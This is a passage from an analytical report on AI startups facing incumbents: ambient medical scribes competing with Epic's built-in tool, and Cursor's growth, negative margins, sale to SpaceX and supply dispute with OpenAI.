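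## Medical scribes: startups and the owner of the patient record

A medical scribe tool listens to a consultation and drafts the note that the doctor would otherwise type. It works in much the same stages as a meeting notetaker, but the finished note belongs in the patient's record. Many American hospitals keep those records in software from one company, Epic Systems. Epic first helped other companies connect their scribes to its software, then built its own scribe.

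### What a clinical note needs

*Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* describes how doctors at Stanford use DAX Copilot from Nuance, a Microsoft subsidiary. The doctor records the conversation in Epic's phone app. Within minutes of the recording ending, a draft appears in four sections of the Epic note: the history of the illness, the physical examination, the results, and the assessment and plan. Another section confirms that the patient knew about the tool and that the doctor checked the text.

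A general meeting summary would be little use as a medical note. Medical speech is full of drug names and doses, and losing the "no" from "no chest pain" reverses the meaning. The tool has to sort a rambling conversation into the order doctors expect, and it can only report examination findings that somebody says aloud. American insurers pay by billing code, so the note also needs the details that justify the code. The supplier has to follow federal privacy rules on health information. Having to copy the draft from one window and paste it into another uses up part of the time the tool was supposed to save the doctor.

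Drafts still contain many mistakes. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, a review of the technology, cites one study in which 70% of draft notes had at least one error and another in which 26.3% of the key clinical elements were missing or wrong. The doctor remains responsible for the note and has to read it before signing.

### How big the market is

Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025), writing for the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, estimated that American health providers spent $600 million on scribes in 2025, 2.4 times as much as in 2024. Microsoft's DAX Copilot led the market, and two startups, Abridge and Ambience, had just reached valuations above $1 billion. According to HIT Consultant (2025), KLAS, a research firm that interviews hospitals about their software, also put Microsoft first, closely followed by Abridge and then Oracle Health, which sells a record system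 that competes with Epic's.

One hospital executive put the price of Microsoft's scribe at "a couple hundred dollars per month per provider". At $200 a month, $600 million would cover about 250,000 clinicians for a year. Investors were expecting many more. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's AI scribe goes live as EHR giant touts strong adoption* reports, citing PitchBook, that they put nearly $1.6 billion into scribe companies in the first nine months of 2025.

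Contracts suggest that the market kept growing in 2026. In September, Abridge won a place on a contract to supply scribes to the Department of Veterans Affairs, which treats more than 9 million veterans (Pennic, 2026, *Abridge Wins Seat on $775.7M VA Enterprise Contract*). The $775.7 million is the value of the whole contract, not Abridge's share. Any dollar estimate for 2026 will depend on how it treats Epic. Menlo leaves out AI features built into existing software, so if an estimate classed Epic's scribe as one of those, a hospital that switched from Abridge to Epic would appear to have stopped spending on scribes.

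### Epic goes from partner to rival

Epic has 43.7% of the American market for record systems in acute-care hospitals and says more than 325 million patients have records in its software. Hospitals spend years installing a record system, and doctors and nurses have it open all day. A scribe company that wants to sell to a large hospital usually has to work with that system.

Epic first partnered with outside suppliers, including Microsoft and Abridge. The partnership was valuable to Abridge, which reached more than 60,000 clinicians at over 100 health systems after partnering with Epic and athenahealth, another record company, according to Sacra's *Epic's embedded AI charting advantage*. At $200 a month each, 60,000 clinicians would bring in $144 million a year, though large customers surely negotiate lower prices. Neither Abridge nor Ambience publishes its revenue, so it has to be estimated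 this way.

Epic announced an AI scribe at its annual customer meeting in August 2025. It released the tool on 4 February 2026 as AI Charting, and now calls it Chart with Art. The tool drafts the note and prepares orders, such as tests or prescriptions, for the doctor to approve. Epic had to invent little of the technology. Its chief executive, Judy Faulkner, described a plan in which Microsoft's software would transcribe the visit and label the speakers, and the note would combine parts written by Microsoft and by Epic (Darwin Research has the details). Epic told Fierce Healthcare that it uses a variety of models through Microsoft's cloud. The release came less than six months after the announcement, a good example of how renting models has shortened the time an incumbent needs to match a startup's technology in Rampell's race.

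Epic licenses the scribe to its customers rather than switching it on for everyone. It had not published a price when the tool came out, though hospital executives expected one close to Microsoft's or lower. Rivals can compete more easily with a scribe that Epic charges for separately than with a free one, as the note-taking example showed. But Rock Health's *Disrupting the disruptor* reports that Doximity, an online network for doctors, launched a free scribe in the summer of 2025.

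### What the hospitals did

*Epic's Ambient Speech Announcement 2025* (Tate and Blauer, 2025) reported KLAS's interviews with 35 customers who had attended Epic's annual meeting in Wisconsin that August. According to *KLAS Report* (Pennic, 2025), about two-thirds reacted positively to Epic's scribe, which they did not yet have, and most expected to adopt it within two years. One customer complained that Epic had wasted their time by encouraging them to work with a partner and then building a competing product. A senior director at another expected to replace the current supplier once Epic's version was ready, and added, "I feel bad for our current vendor." Customers who travel to Epic's annual meeting are likely to view the company more favorably than its other customers do.

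A larger survey found much the same attitude. Between October 2025 and March 2026, Redesign Health, a company that starts and funds health businesses, surveyed 112 executives at hospital systems that use Epic. In its report, *The Epic Effect* (2026), 71% describe their organization as "Epic-first", meaning that it uses Epic's products whenever possible. None prefer outside suppliers by default. Asked why they had chosen Epic over an outside product, 48% said Epic's product was good enough, and 49% said an outside product would need to show a significantly higher return.

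Yet when the same executives picked the four areas where a new startup had the best chance against Epic, scribing ranked first, also with 48%. Redesign suspects that they were remembering scribes they had tried before Epic had one. They may instead have been answering two different questions. An executive can believe that a startup will make a better scribe and still buy Epic's, because the purchasing committee decides on criteria other than quality.

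Seven organizations were using Epic's scribe at its release, according to TechTarget's *Epic's AI Charting goes live*, and more than 60 were using it by August 2026, according to MarketScale's *Epic is turning its EHR into an AI command center*. That is fast growth, but Epic has hundreds of customers, and the count doesn't show how many doctors at each organization use the scribe. Epic's figure that over 85% of its customers use its AI covers everything from billing to patient messages, so it shows little about scribes.

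Individual hospitals have gone different ways:

- Group Health Cooperative of South Central Wisconsin developed the tool with Epic and was the first to use it.
- Mount Nittany Health in Pennsylvania, a customer of Microsoft's scribe, planned to use Epic's, and its chief health information officer said that only the price could change her mind. Penn Medicine was in talks with Epic. Other hospitals told Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems explore Epic’s AI scribe* that existing contracts tied them to another supplier.
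- Houston Methodist became the first to use Epic's scribe for bedside nurses, in March 2026. By August, 11 health systems were doing so.
- Northwestern Medicine in Chicago chose Abridge after comparing several suppliers, Abridge (2026) announced in July.

Microsoft's scribe, DAX Copilot, looks more exposed to competition from Epic than Abridge's does. KLAS found that Microsoft's customers were the most confident about eventually moving to Epic alone, largely because Microsoft had helped build Epic's tool. Unlike Abridge, though, Microsoft can still earn something from a hospital that drops its scribe for Epic's.

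### Is the built-in version good enough?

The best comparison of scribes so far is *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), a randomized trial at the University of California, Los Angeles. For two months from November 2024, researchers assigned 238 outpatient doctors in 14 specialties to use DAX Copilot, use a scribe from the startup Nabla, or work as usual. The main measure was the time doctors spent writing notes, taken from computer logs.

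| | DAX Copilot | Nabla |
|---|---|---|
| Share of visits in which doctors used it | 33.5% | 29.5% |
| Change in note-writing time against usual care | −1.7% | −9.5% |
| 95% confidence interval for that change | −9.4% to +5.9% | −17.2% to −1.8% |
| Change in reported task load (scale of 0 to 400) | −39.9 | −31.7 |
| Doctors' rating of how often serious inaccuracies occurred (five-point scale) | 2.7 | 2.8 |

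Nabla saved a measurable amount of time, but DAX Copilot did not. The trial compared each tool with usual care, not with the other tool, and a rough calculation from the published intervals suggests that the difference between them is borderline statistically significant. The savings look small partly because doctors used the tools in only about a third of visits. If all of Nabla's saving came from those visits, it cut note-writing time in them by about 32%.

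The doctors rated the two tools about the same, so a hospital that chose a scribe by asking its doctors would not have learned about the difference in the logs. If users can't tell two products apart, the purchasing committee will decide on price and convenience, and both favour the company that already runs the record.

*Comparative effectiveness of ambient documentation tools in primary care* (Moura, Mishuris and colleagues, 2026) compared tools in ordinary use, following 163 primary care clinicians at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, from January 2024 to June 2025. DAX Copilot worked inside the patient record from the beginning, while Abridge's users had to copy and paste their notes until the hospital connected the tool to the record. A third product, from IKS Health, sent recordings to human scribes, who returned a note hours later. It did worse than DAX Copilot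 on every measure.

Abridge and DAX Copilot performed similarly. Abridge's users did 25 seconds (0.007 hours) less after-hours work a day, but the share of notes they signed within two days was 2.8 percentage points lower, which the copying and pasting may partly explain. The study was not randomized, Abridge's users had sicker patients, and only 17 clinicians used Abridge, compared with 68 on DAX Copilot. Moura and colleagues also calculate that Abridge saved its users about 30 hours a year compared with their own earlier habits, but their daily figure of 3.3 minutes comes to only 20 hours even for someone who works all 365 days.

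These results fall far short of the sales pitch. Tully and colleagues write that scribes cut documentation time by more than 50%, and that clinicians spend about an hour documenting for every five hours of care. On that ratio, eight hours of care would come with 96 minutes of documentation. Halving it would save 48 minutes, while a 9.5% cut would save about nine. The American Hospital Association's *6 Health Systems Enhancing Care Delivery with Ambient AI Scribes* (2026) summarizes a study of five academic medical centers that used Ambience, DAX Copilot or Abridge with Epic. The study found modest time savings and about one extra visit per clinician every two weeks. Group Health reports saving up to 60 minutes a day per clinician, but that figure is a maximum and comes from a cooperative that helped Epic develop the product.

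The Los Angeles and Massachusetts studies ended before Epic's scribe came out, so they test it only indirectly, through the Microsoft technology it shares with DAX Copilot. If that technology is a fair guide, Epic's scribe is probably about as good as the others. Mount Nittany's information chief reached the same view after watching demonstrations, and expected the real difference to come later, from connections to the rest of the record. Trials so far suggest that the leading scribes differ by minutes a day, a small difference for a startup that has to be clearly better to be considered.

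### Access to the record

Epic argues that a scribe should use the patient's history. Its tool can draw on the whole record, so a draft can take account of a diagnosis from three years ago that nobody mentioned during the visit, and a blood test order can be ready when the doctor opens the note. The hospital also has only one supplier to approve and to call when something breaks. HIT Consultant (2026) describes outside scribes as "guests in the house" and calls Epic's tool an existential threat to them.

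The startups answer that Epic has many other things to build. Epic tracks 167 projects from its 2025 meeting alone, and 76 were still in progress a year later. Specialist companies improve their scribes faster and can support unusual specialties and languages first. Abridge worked in several languages from the start at Mass General Brigham, while DAX Copilot at first handled only English. Waiting for Epic also holds hospitals back. In a survey by Qventus, which sells AI software to hospitals, 74% of technology leaders called reliance on their record supplier an obstacle to their AI plans, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Reliance on EHR vendors' tech roadmap slows down AI progress*. Axios' *Health tech startups grapple with EHRs' embrace of AI* (2026) reports that Bob Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, said health care's giants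 are "too big to fail in health care, and yet they almost always do".

Epic has not blocked other scribes. When Faulkner announced the tool, she said customers could go on using outside scribes. Pennic (2025) reports in *Onvida Health and Ambience Healthcare Launch Ambient AI Integration with Epic* that Ambience launched its own connection to Epic at Onvida Health two weeks after the announcement. A year after the announcement, Abridge was still adding functions that run inside record systems. Epic had a practical reason to allow this, since blocking outside scribes would have broken tools its customers were paying for. In terms of Balfour's cycle, Epic has turned the most successful outside product into a feature without cutting off the companies that made it popular.

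Whether other companies' scribes get the same access to the record as Epic's own is a separate question. At Epic's August 2026 meeting, Cleveland Clinic and John Muir Health described their experience with various scribes, according to a doctor's notes, *UGM FOMO generator pac02 ambient scribes to IP and ED* (Lin, 2026). One limit was that in hospital wards the scribe could not update the problem list, which lists a patient's current conditions. The notes don't make clear whether this was because of Epic's rules or the scribes themselves. If Epic's scribe can soon update that list and the others still can't, hospitals will have a reason to switch to it even if it doesn't write better notes.

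### Selling more than the note

The scribe companies have responded by trying to depend less on scribing. Abridge worked with the insurer Highmark on prior authorization, the approval an insurer requires before it pays for some treatments. In April 2026, Abridge launched a tool that answers clinical questions using the patient's record, and by August more than 300 health systems had adopted it, according to Abridge (2026). Hospitals can now give the tool to every clinician, however they write their notes. A hospital could therefore move its notes to Epic and remain an Abridge customer, which it could not have done two years earlier.

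Ambience expanded into nursing in June 2026 with software that summarizes patients and fills in the charts where nurses log measurements (Pennic, 2026, *Ambience Healthcare Unveils AI-Native Inpatient Nursing Suite to Reduce Cognitive Burden*). Nurses at Houston Methodist were already using Epic's scribe by then. Hospital wards are a harder setting for scribes than doctors' offices because a patient's stay has no single conversation to record. In one hospital rollout that Lin describes, only two of the first ten enthusiasts kept using the scribe, though about 100 people use it now.

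Abridge can also sell where Epic's scribe isn't available. Its Department of Veterans Affairs contract covers the department's older record system and the federal one replacing it, neither of which is Epic's. Granola has a similar advantage because it works with every call service, but in Abridge's market the other record companies are also building scribes, and Oracle's was already third in KLAS's ranking.

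Commure, a $6 billion company backed by the investment firm General Catalyst, has taken the most drastic course. It wants to become a major supplier of record systems, and it has a partnership with the hospital chain HCA, according to Axios. This strategy fits Rampell's advice to own the product customers start with, but it is slow and expensive, and hospitals that have just spent years installing Epic are among the least likely customers.

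## Coding tools: Cursor, its suppliers and its sale

Microsoft's position with programmers was as strong as Epic's is with hospitals. It owns GitHub, where developers keep much of the world's software, and Visual Studio Code (VS Code), the most popular program for writing it. In 2021 it introduced GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests the next lines of a program while the developer types. Two years later the San Francisco startup Anysphere released Cursor, an editor with AI built in, which overtook Copilot among individual developers. The companies that supplied Cursor's models were a more serious threat to it than Microsoft was. By August 2026 Cursor belonged to SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which had merged with Musk's model maker, xAI, that February.

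### How Cursor got past GitHub Copilot

Copilot was a plug-in for an editor that developers already had. It cost individuals $10 a month, and companies could add it to their existing Microsoft contracts. Asplund estimates in *Why SpaceX bought Cursor* that Copilot's annualized revenue was $400 million in November 2024, about six times Cursor's $65 million.

Anysphere got around Microsoft's distribution advantage by building Cursor as a modified copy of the open-source core of VS Code, Microsoft's own editor. Developers who switched kept their layout, shortcuts and most of their extensions. They could try Cursor in a few minutes without anyone's approval, whereas a doctor can't replace a hospital's record system alone.

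The product was also noticeably better for developers. A program may have thousands of files, and a function in one often depends on a rule in another. Early versions of Copilot built their prompts mostly from the file on the screen and a few others that were open. Cursor indexed the whole project in advance, cutting the files into pieces and turning each piece into a list of numbers representing its meaning. When a developer made a request, Cursor found the pieces closest to it in meaning and sent them to the model along with the request. The model could then use the project's own functions instead of guessing what they were called.

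Cursor also let a developer describe a change once and apply it across several files. Adding a phone number to a customer's account, for example, may mean changing a web form, a database query and a set of tests. Cursor proposed all the edits together, and the developer accepted or rejected each one. Copilot's suggestions appeared only where the developer was typing.

Finally, Cursor offered a choice of models. Copilot ran only on OpenAI's models until late October 2024. Its owner, Microsoft, had invested billions in OpenAI and had less reason than Cursor to add rival models quickly. Many developers thought Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, wrote better code, and Cursor's customers could use it months before Copilot's could. Developers chose Cursor partly because it seemed neutral about which model powered it, according to Ehsan's *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just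 Renamed It Grok Build* (2026).

By early 2025 GitHub had added versions of all three for $10 a month, half Cursor's price. Cursor's revenue still grew about twelvefold that year. Cursor probably overtook Copilot in revenue from individuals around the middle of 2025, when its own revenue, then mostly from individuals, passed Asplund's estimate of Copilot's total revenue the previous autumn. The date is uncertain because GitHub doesn't publish Copilot's revenue by type of customer.

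Microsoft was only months behind, a delay that hardly mattered in office software. It mattered more in coding, probably because of who chooses the tool and how easily they can judge it. Programmers often choose their own tools, use them all day and find out within minutes whether the code works. By contrast, an IT department picks the meeting notetaker, and the doctors in the Los Angeles trial gave two scribes similar ratings although one saved more time.

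### Two revenue figures for June 2026

Cursor clearly grew, but its size at the time of the sale is uncertain. The early estimates below come from Asplund and from Sacra's *SpaceX Buys Cursor to Own Coding Stack*. PitchBook (2026), which sells data on private companies, gives a figure for April 2026. Barchart and Tech Jack Solutions report very different numbers for June.

| Date | Annualized revenue | Origin |
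|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | About $100 million | Sacra's estimate |
| March 2025 | $200 million | Sacra's estimate |
| June 2025 | More than $500 million | Cursor's announcement |
| November 2025 | More than $1 billion | Cursor's announcement |
| End of 2025 | $1.2 billion | Asplund's estimate |
| April 2026 | $2 billion | PitchBook |
| June 2026 | About $2.6 billion | Barchart |
| May or early June 2026 | $4 billion or more | Sacra's estimate; unnamed sources, via Tech Jack Solutions |

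(Asplund in one place dates the $4 billion to 2025. That must be a slip for 2026, because the same sentence puts the end of 2025 at $1.2 billion.)

The two figures may differ because $2.6 billion counts only sales to businesses and $4 billion counts all sales. Individuals would then account for the other $1.4 billion, which is plausible for a product that started with them. But Barchart calls the $2.6 billion Cursor's annualized revenue, without limiting it to businesses.

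The two figures may instead reflect different dates. Growth from $1.2 billion at the end of December to $2 billion on 21 April is roughly 15% a month, and another eight weeks at that rate gives about $2.6 billion. But PitchBook's $2 billion may already have been out of date. If Cursor reached $2 billion at the end of February, it was growing by about 29% a month and at that rate would have passed $4 billion by the end of May. Without audited accounts, it is safest to say that Cursor's annualized revenue was between $2.6 billion and $4 billion when SpaceX agreed to buy it, which makes the $60 billion price 15 to 23 times revenue.

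Its valuation had been rising just as fast. Analytics Drift, a newsletter, lists valuations of $2.5 billion in January 2025, $9 billion in May and $29.3 billion in November.

### Claude Code and Codex

Anthropic, whose models Cursor was reselling, launched Claude Code in February 2025. It runs in the terminal, the text window where developers type commands, so it needs no editor. The developer describes a task, and the model finds the relevant files, changes them, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again. The developer mostly reviews the result instead of writing the code. OpenAI followed with Codex, which works similarly.

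Asplund estimates that Claude Code overtook Cursor in annualized revenue in late 2025 and reached $2.5 billion in February 2026, and that Codex was at $1 billion in January 2026. He attributes much of the shift to Opus 4.5, a Claude model that Anthropic released in November 2025. Once a model could finish a task without help, developers had less need for an editor designed for writing code line by line. Cursor declared a state of emergency and made training its own model a priority.

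Altman had warned in 2024 that better models would wipe out startups whose products made up for a model's weaknesses. Each improvement in the models had made Cursor more useful, so it was not an obvious example. It also had its own agents, and its chief executive, Michael Truell, told a conference in late 2025 that handing whole tasks to AI would spread from coding to other office work. But as the agents improved, they depended more on the model, which Cursor was renting from its competitors.

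Cursor's competitors could also bundle their coding tools with their other products. Anthropic includes Claude Code in paid Claude subscriptions, and OpenAI includes Codex in paid ChatGPT subscriptions. A developer who already pays for ChatGPT can use Codex at no extra cost up to the usage limit, much like the free version in the note-taking example. Bundling also makes the revenue estimates for Claude Code and Codex uncertain, because they depend on how much of each subscription is counted as payment for coding.

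Cursor's revenue still roughly doubled or tripled in the first half of 2026, after Claude Code had overtaken it. The market was growing quickly enough for all three, and many developers used more than one tool.

### Paying a rival's list price

Growth did not make Cursor profitable. Asplund puts its gross margin at about −20%, meaning it spent about $1.20 serving customers for every dollar they paid. At an annualized revenue of $4 billion, that is a loss of about $800 million a year before engineers' salaries.

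Model makers charge by the *token*, a fragment of text on average a little shorter than a word. OpenAI charges $5 per million tokens that GPT-5.6 Sol reads and $30 per million that it writes, according to tbreak, a technology site. Suppose a developer pays $20 a month for a coding tool, which sends the model 1.8 million tokens over the month and gets back 500,000. At OpenAI's prices, her use costs $9 plus $15, or $24, which is $4 more than she pays.

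If she is Cursor's customer, Cursor pays OpenAI the $24 and loses $4, a gross margin of −20%. (Large customers negotiate discounts, so the token counts are only illustrative. They reproduce Asplund's estimate by design.)

If she uses Codex, OpenAI pays only what it costs to serve her. *SpaceX will officially acquire Cursor for $60 billion* (Nusca, 2026) reports that, according to leaked accounts, OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and a cost of revenue of $7.5 billion in 2025, or about 57 cents per dollar of sales. That average covers ChatGPT as well as the API, so it is only a rough guide to the cost of serving a programmer.

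| Who serves the developer | She pays | Cost of the model | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor, with GPT-5.6 Sol at the API price | $20.00 | $24.00 | −$4.00 |
| OpenAI, through Codex | $20.00 | About $13.80 | About $6.20 |
| Cursor, with Grok 4.6 at the API price | $20.00 | $6.60 | $13.40 |

The table doesn't show that OpenAI makes more from this developer as a Cursor customer than as a Codex subscriber, which favours Cursor. When Cursor serves her, OpenAI collects $24 for work that costs it $13.80, so it makes about $10.20, compared with $6.20 from a Codex subscription. On these numbers, OpenAI had a financial reason to let Cursor keep her.

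But the extra money comes from Cursor's investors, who can't cover the loss forever. If Cursor limits her to $20 worth of use to break even, OpenAI can offer her 74% more use for the same $20 and also break even. Cursor's customers can also switch to Claude with a click, in which case OpenAI earns nothing from them, while Codex subscribers can't switch to Claude within Codex. Tunguz wrote in April 2026 that Cursor's reliance on competitors for its models squeezed its margins.

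Cursor could spend less on its suppliers' models by persuading customers to use cheaper ones. It released the first version of its own coding model, Composer, in October 2025. By July 2026 its pricing pages described a pool of "first-party" models with a separate usage allowance, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026), which tracks changes to software documentation. The pool consisted of Composer 2.5, Grok 4.5, and Auto, a setting that lets Cursor choose the model. Supermarkets similarly sell their own brands alongside famous ones, and earn more when customers choose the store brand.

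Even if only half of the developer's use in the example moved to a model at Grok 4.6's price of $2 and $6 per million tokens, Cursor's cost of serving her would fall to $15.30 and its gross margin on her would rise from −20% to about 24%. But the cheaper model has to be good enough that she doesn't mind the switch, and training such a model takes a great deal of computing power.

### SpaceX's option and purchase

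On 21 April 2026, SpaceX announced that it could either buy Cursor for $60 billion later in the year or pay $10 billion for the companies' joint work (Bloomberg, *SpaceX Has Deal for Right to Acquire Cursor for $60 Billion*, 2026). Asplund says the deal gave Cursor access to xAI's data centers, which were expanding to more than 700,000 AI chips. In return, xAI would get Cursor's records of which AI suggestions developers had accepted and how they had changed them, which are valuable for training a coding model.

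xAI badly needed the customers too. Use of its models had fallen 90% from its peak by April, according to Tunguz, who describes the $10 billion as the price of an option on distribution that SpaceX had failed to keep for itself. PitchBook read the deal as a bet that a lack of computing power was what held Cursor back, with the $10 billion payment as a hedge.

In mid-June, days after its shares began trading, SpaceX exercised its option to buy Cursor for $60 billion in stock. Asplund puts SpaceX's value at $1.25 trillion when it announced the option and $2.5 trillion when it exercised it, so the deal cost its shareholders about 2.4% of the company instead of 4.8%. Franco, in *SpaceX acquires AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion*, calls it the largest purchase of a venture-backed startup on record.

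In July, before the sale closed, the two companies released Grok 4.5, which SpaceX says it trained alongside Cursor, and made it available on every Cursor plan. Musk described it as a match for Anthropic's Opus models at a lower cost, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The purchase closed on 14 August, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI to Cut Cursor Off From Its Models After SpaceX Acquisition* (2026) and later reports.

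### The cutoff that OpenAI announced and then dropped

Two weeks later, on 28 August, OpenAI told SpaceX that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November and would withhold Astra, its next model. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explains that the contract gave OpenAI a limited period to cancel after a change of owner, and that 12 November was the latest date allowed.

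OpenAI's stated reason was that it could not trust SpaceX to keep to its terms. It said that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath earlier in 2026 that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service by using the output of OpenAI's models to train its own. Both companies are now part of SpaceX.

OpenAI also had an obvious commercial motive, since Cursor competes with Codex. The research firm IDC (2026) wrote that the withdrawal would strengthen Codex. The timing doesn't settle which motive mattered more. OpenAI had supplied Cursor for nearly four years, including more than a year in which Codex competed with it, so competition alone had not led OpenAI to stop. But the sale gave OpenAI a contractual way out that it may not have had before.

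The stated reason is more than a pretext, though, because the records that made Cursor valuable to xAI would naturally include code that OpenAI's models had written for Cursor's customers. Under its new owner, Cursor was unusually well placed to repeat what Musk had admitted to.

Truell, by then a SpaceX executive, replied that the companies were still talking and that Cursor had treated OpenAI's platform as neutral infrastructure for years, according to Crowdfund Insider's *OpenAI Terminates Cursor Collab Following SpaceX Acquisition*.

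Anthropic, Cursor's most important supplier, did the opposite of OpenAI. Hours after the announcement, its co-founder Tom Brown said it would add computing capacity for Claude models in Cursor, according to a report carried by Euronext. Anthropic competes with Cursor through Claude Code at least as directly as OpenAI does through Codex. But according to Asplund, it also rents computing power from SpaceX, Cursor's owner, for $1.25 billion a month, which IDC considers a plausible reason to stay on good terms.

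The cutoff never took effect, so developers kept access to OpenAI's existing models in Cursor. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI extended the deadline when it arrived on 12 November, and that the two companies announced a new agreement on 2 December. OpenAI will keep supplying its models, now including Astra, with stronger protections over how SpaceX can use them and their output. Reuters also describes the agreement as a reversal in *OpenAI Reverses Plan To Cut SpaceX-Owned Grok Build Access To Its Models* (2026). If the cutoff had gone ahead, developers could still have used OpenAI's models in Cursor by paying OpenAI directly for API access.

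OpenAI came back once it had protections over output, which suggests that its concern about training was real. Cursor also had better alternatives than it would have had a year earlier. On GDPval, a test of professional work tasks, Cursor lists SpaceX's later Grok 4.7 at 1,695 points, against 1,542 for GPT-6 Astra and 1,735 for Anthropic's Fable 5.1. SpaceX chose which results to publish, but if they are roughly right, Cursor could have survived losing Astra, though it would have been inconvenient.

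Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* that the European Union's law on switching cloud providers protects customers who leave a supplier but not those dropped by one, so it would not have helped Cursor.

### When a supplier gains by serving its rivals badly

Suppliers rarely cut a customer off, and it is public when they do. A supplier could also keep selling to a rival but give it slower responses, lower input limits or fewer features than its own product gets. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) uses a mathematical model to work out when this would be profitable.

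In the model, one company supplies AI models to a number of rival applications and also runs an application of its own. It chooses how good a service to give each of them. Better service for its own application wins customers, as does worse service for its rivals. But if it treats its rivals too badly, some will leave and stop paying. The supplier gives its own application better service than its rivals when

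α × m × S × (1 − S + s) > p × ρ × η ÷ q

The left side is what the supplier gains in sales of its own application:

- α is the share of an application's quality that comes from the model service.
- m is the supplier's profit margin on each customer of its own application.
- S is its application's share of the market, and s is the share of each rival.

The right side is the API revenue it risks losing:

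- p is the price a rival pays for access.
- ρ is the probability that a rival stays in the market.
- η is how strongly rivals react to the quality of service. If η is 2, a 1% drop in quality drives away 2% of them.
- q is the quality of the service they get.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that half of an application's quality comes from the model, the supplier's application has half the market at a margin of $2, and each rival has a tenth of the market. The left side is 0.5 × 2 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 30 cents. If access costs 20 cents, ρ and q are both 0.5, and η is 1, the right side is 20 cents, so the supplier favours its own application. If rivals can switch to another supplier more easily, so that η is 2, the right side rises to 40 cents and the supplier no longer gains by favouring itself.

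Of the 30 cents, 25 come from improving the supplier's own application and five from holding rivals back. So a supplier that meets Besanson's condition may mainly be building a good product, and a regulator that found a gap in quality would still have to work out which effect caused it.

The model assumes a single supplier. Besanson argues that many business customers do depend on one, but acknowledges that the incentive is weaker where rivals can easily switch. Cursor could switch more easily than most, since offering several companies' models was one of its selling points.

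Besanson did not estimate the model from market data either. He ranked the real companies using public adoption figures from April 2026 and his own judgments, and he describes the result as a comparison of risks. He finds that conditions at Google and OpenAI are the most likely to lead to favouritism. He rates Anthropic's risk as low in consumer products but elevated in coding, where Claude Code competes with tools built on the same API.

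The model also assumes that rivals pay a flat fee, and this simplification matters more for Cursor. Under a flat fee, the supplier loses API revenue only if a rival leaves altogether. But Cursor pays by the token, so Anthropic or OpenAI loses some API revenue with every customer it wins from Cursor, even if Cursor stays. Favouritism is therefore less attractive than the condition implies. In the earlier example, OpenAI would give up $10.20 to gain $6.20.

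The condition also leaves out money that passes between the companies for other reasons. Anthropic pays SpaceX $15 billion a year for computing, and that spending may explain Anthropic's behaviour better than any term in the condition.

Besanson does describe one tactic that resembles OpenAI's plan. A supplier can keep selling its ordinary models to rivals but reserve its strongest one for itself and chosen partners. He expects this advantage to last longer than the advantage from slow service, because other suppliers can't easily match the best model. In August OpenAI proposed to withhold Astra from Cursor but keep its older models available there until November. In Besanson's economic model, suppliers care only about profit, so it can't show whether OpenAI proposed this to help Codex or because it distrusted Musk.

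Outsiders could test for the less visible kind of favouritism by sending the same coding tasks to the same model through Claude Code and through Cursor, many times and at different hours, and comparing the speed, limits and failures. Because the two tools give the model different instructions, the fairest comparison would use simple requests whose results depend little on those instructions.

### Windsurf

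Windsurf, another AI editor and Cursor's closest rival, faced the same threat from a supplier a year before Cursor did and had less time to respond. It had $82 million in annualized revenue in July 2025, by Asplund's estimate. OpenAI had been trying to buy it that spring, and in June Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude because it didn't want to supply a company that a competitor might soon own. The purchase then fell through. In July, Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and some of its engineers, and within days Cognition, which makes a coding agent called Devin, bought what remained. Cognition had $492 million in annualized revenue by April 2026. Unlike Cursor, Windsurf had no owner with its own model and no data centers that Anthropic wanted to rent, and it was much too small for its suppliers to miss the revenue.

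### Did the model makers absorb Cursor?

Cursor is strong evidence against the thesis that an incumbent can absorb a startup's product through distribution alone. Microsoft owned the editor and the place where developers stored their code, had early access to OpenAI's models, reached the market two years before Cursor and charged half as much. Cursor still grew beyond a small product for enthusiasts.

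The version of the argument that relies on the model maker's lower costs does better. Claude Code and Codex offered much of what Cursor did, inside subscriptions that many developers already had. Cursor kept its customers, but it did so by selling model use for less than it paid. Its revenue shows that people wanted a standalone coding tool, and its margin suggests they would have bought less of it at a price that covered the cost. Most AI applications have positive gross margins, so Cursor's was unusually bad, and it responded by moving beyond pure reselling.

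A model maker now owns Cursor, which a supporter of the thesis could cite, but the price counts against the thesis. SpaceX paid $60 billion even though it already had its own models, chips and coding tool, which is a lot for something a model maker can supposedly add in a few weeks. Franco attributes the purchase to xAI's failure to build a coding tool that developers actually used. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that on 30 November SpaceX renamed Cursor Grok Build, after its own models, but kept the software that had made it popular.

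Developers still choose Cursor, open it and pay for it on its own, so AI coding has not become a mere feature in the sense used here. But the company behind it, which relied mostly on other companies' models, did not stay independent. Cursor might have reached a healthy margin by itself once Composer was good enough, but the sale came too early to tell. Its investors and founders did extremely well, but a founder hoping for the same outcome should know that it depended heavily on a buyer with spare data centers, few customers for its models and a soaring share price.

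It will be hard to tell from SpaceX's accounts how Cursor does after the sale. Revenue at SpaceX's AI division rose from $2.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $7.56 billion in the third, according to *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026). SpaceX owned Cursor for the last seven weeks of the third quarter. At an annualized revenue of $2.6 billion to $4 billion, Cursor would have contributed between $340 million and $530 million, about a tenth of the increase at most. The division's revenue also includes computing capacity leased to companies such as Anthropic and Google, so Cursor could lose half its customers without the loss being noticeable in the total.

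## General assistants: ChatGPT and Perplexity against Google

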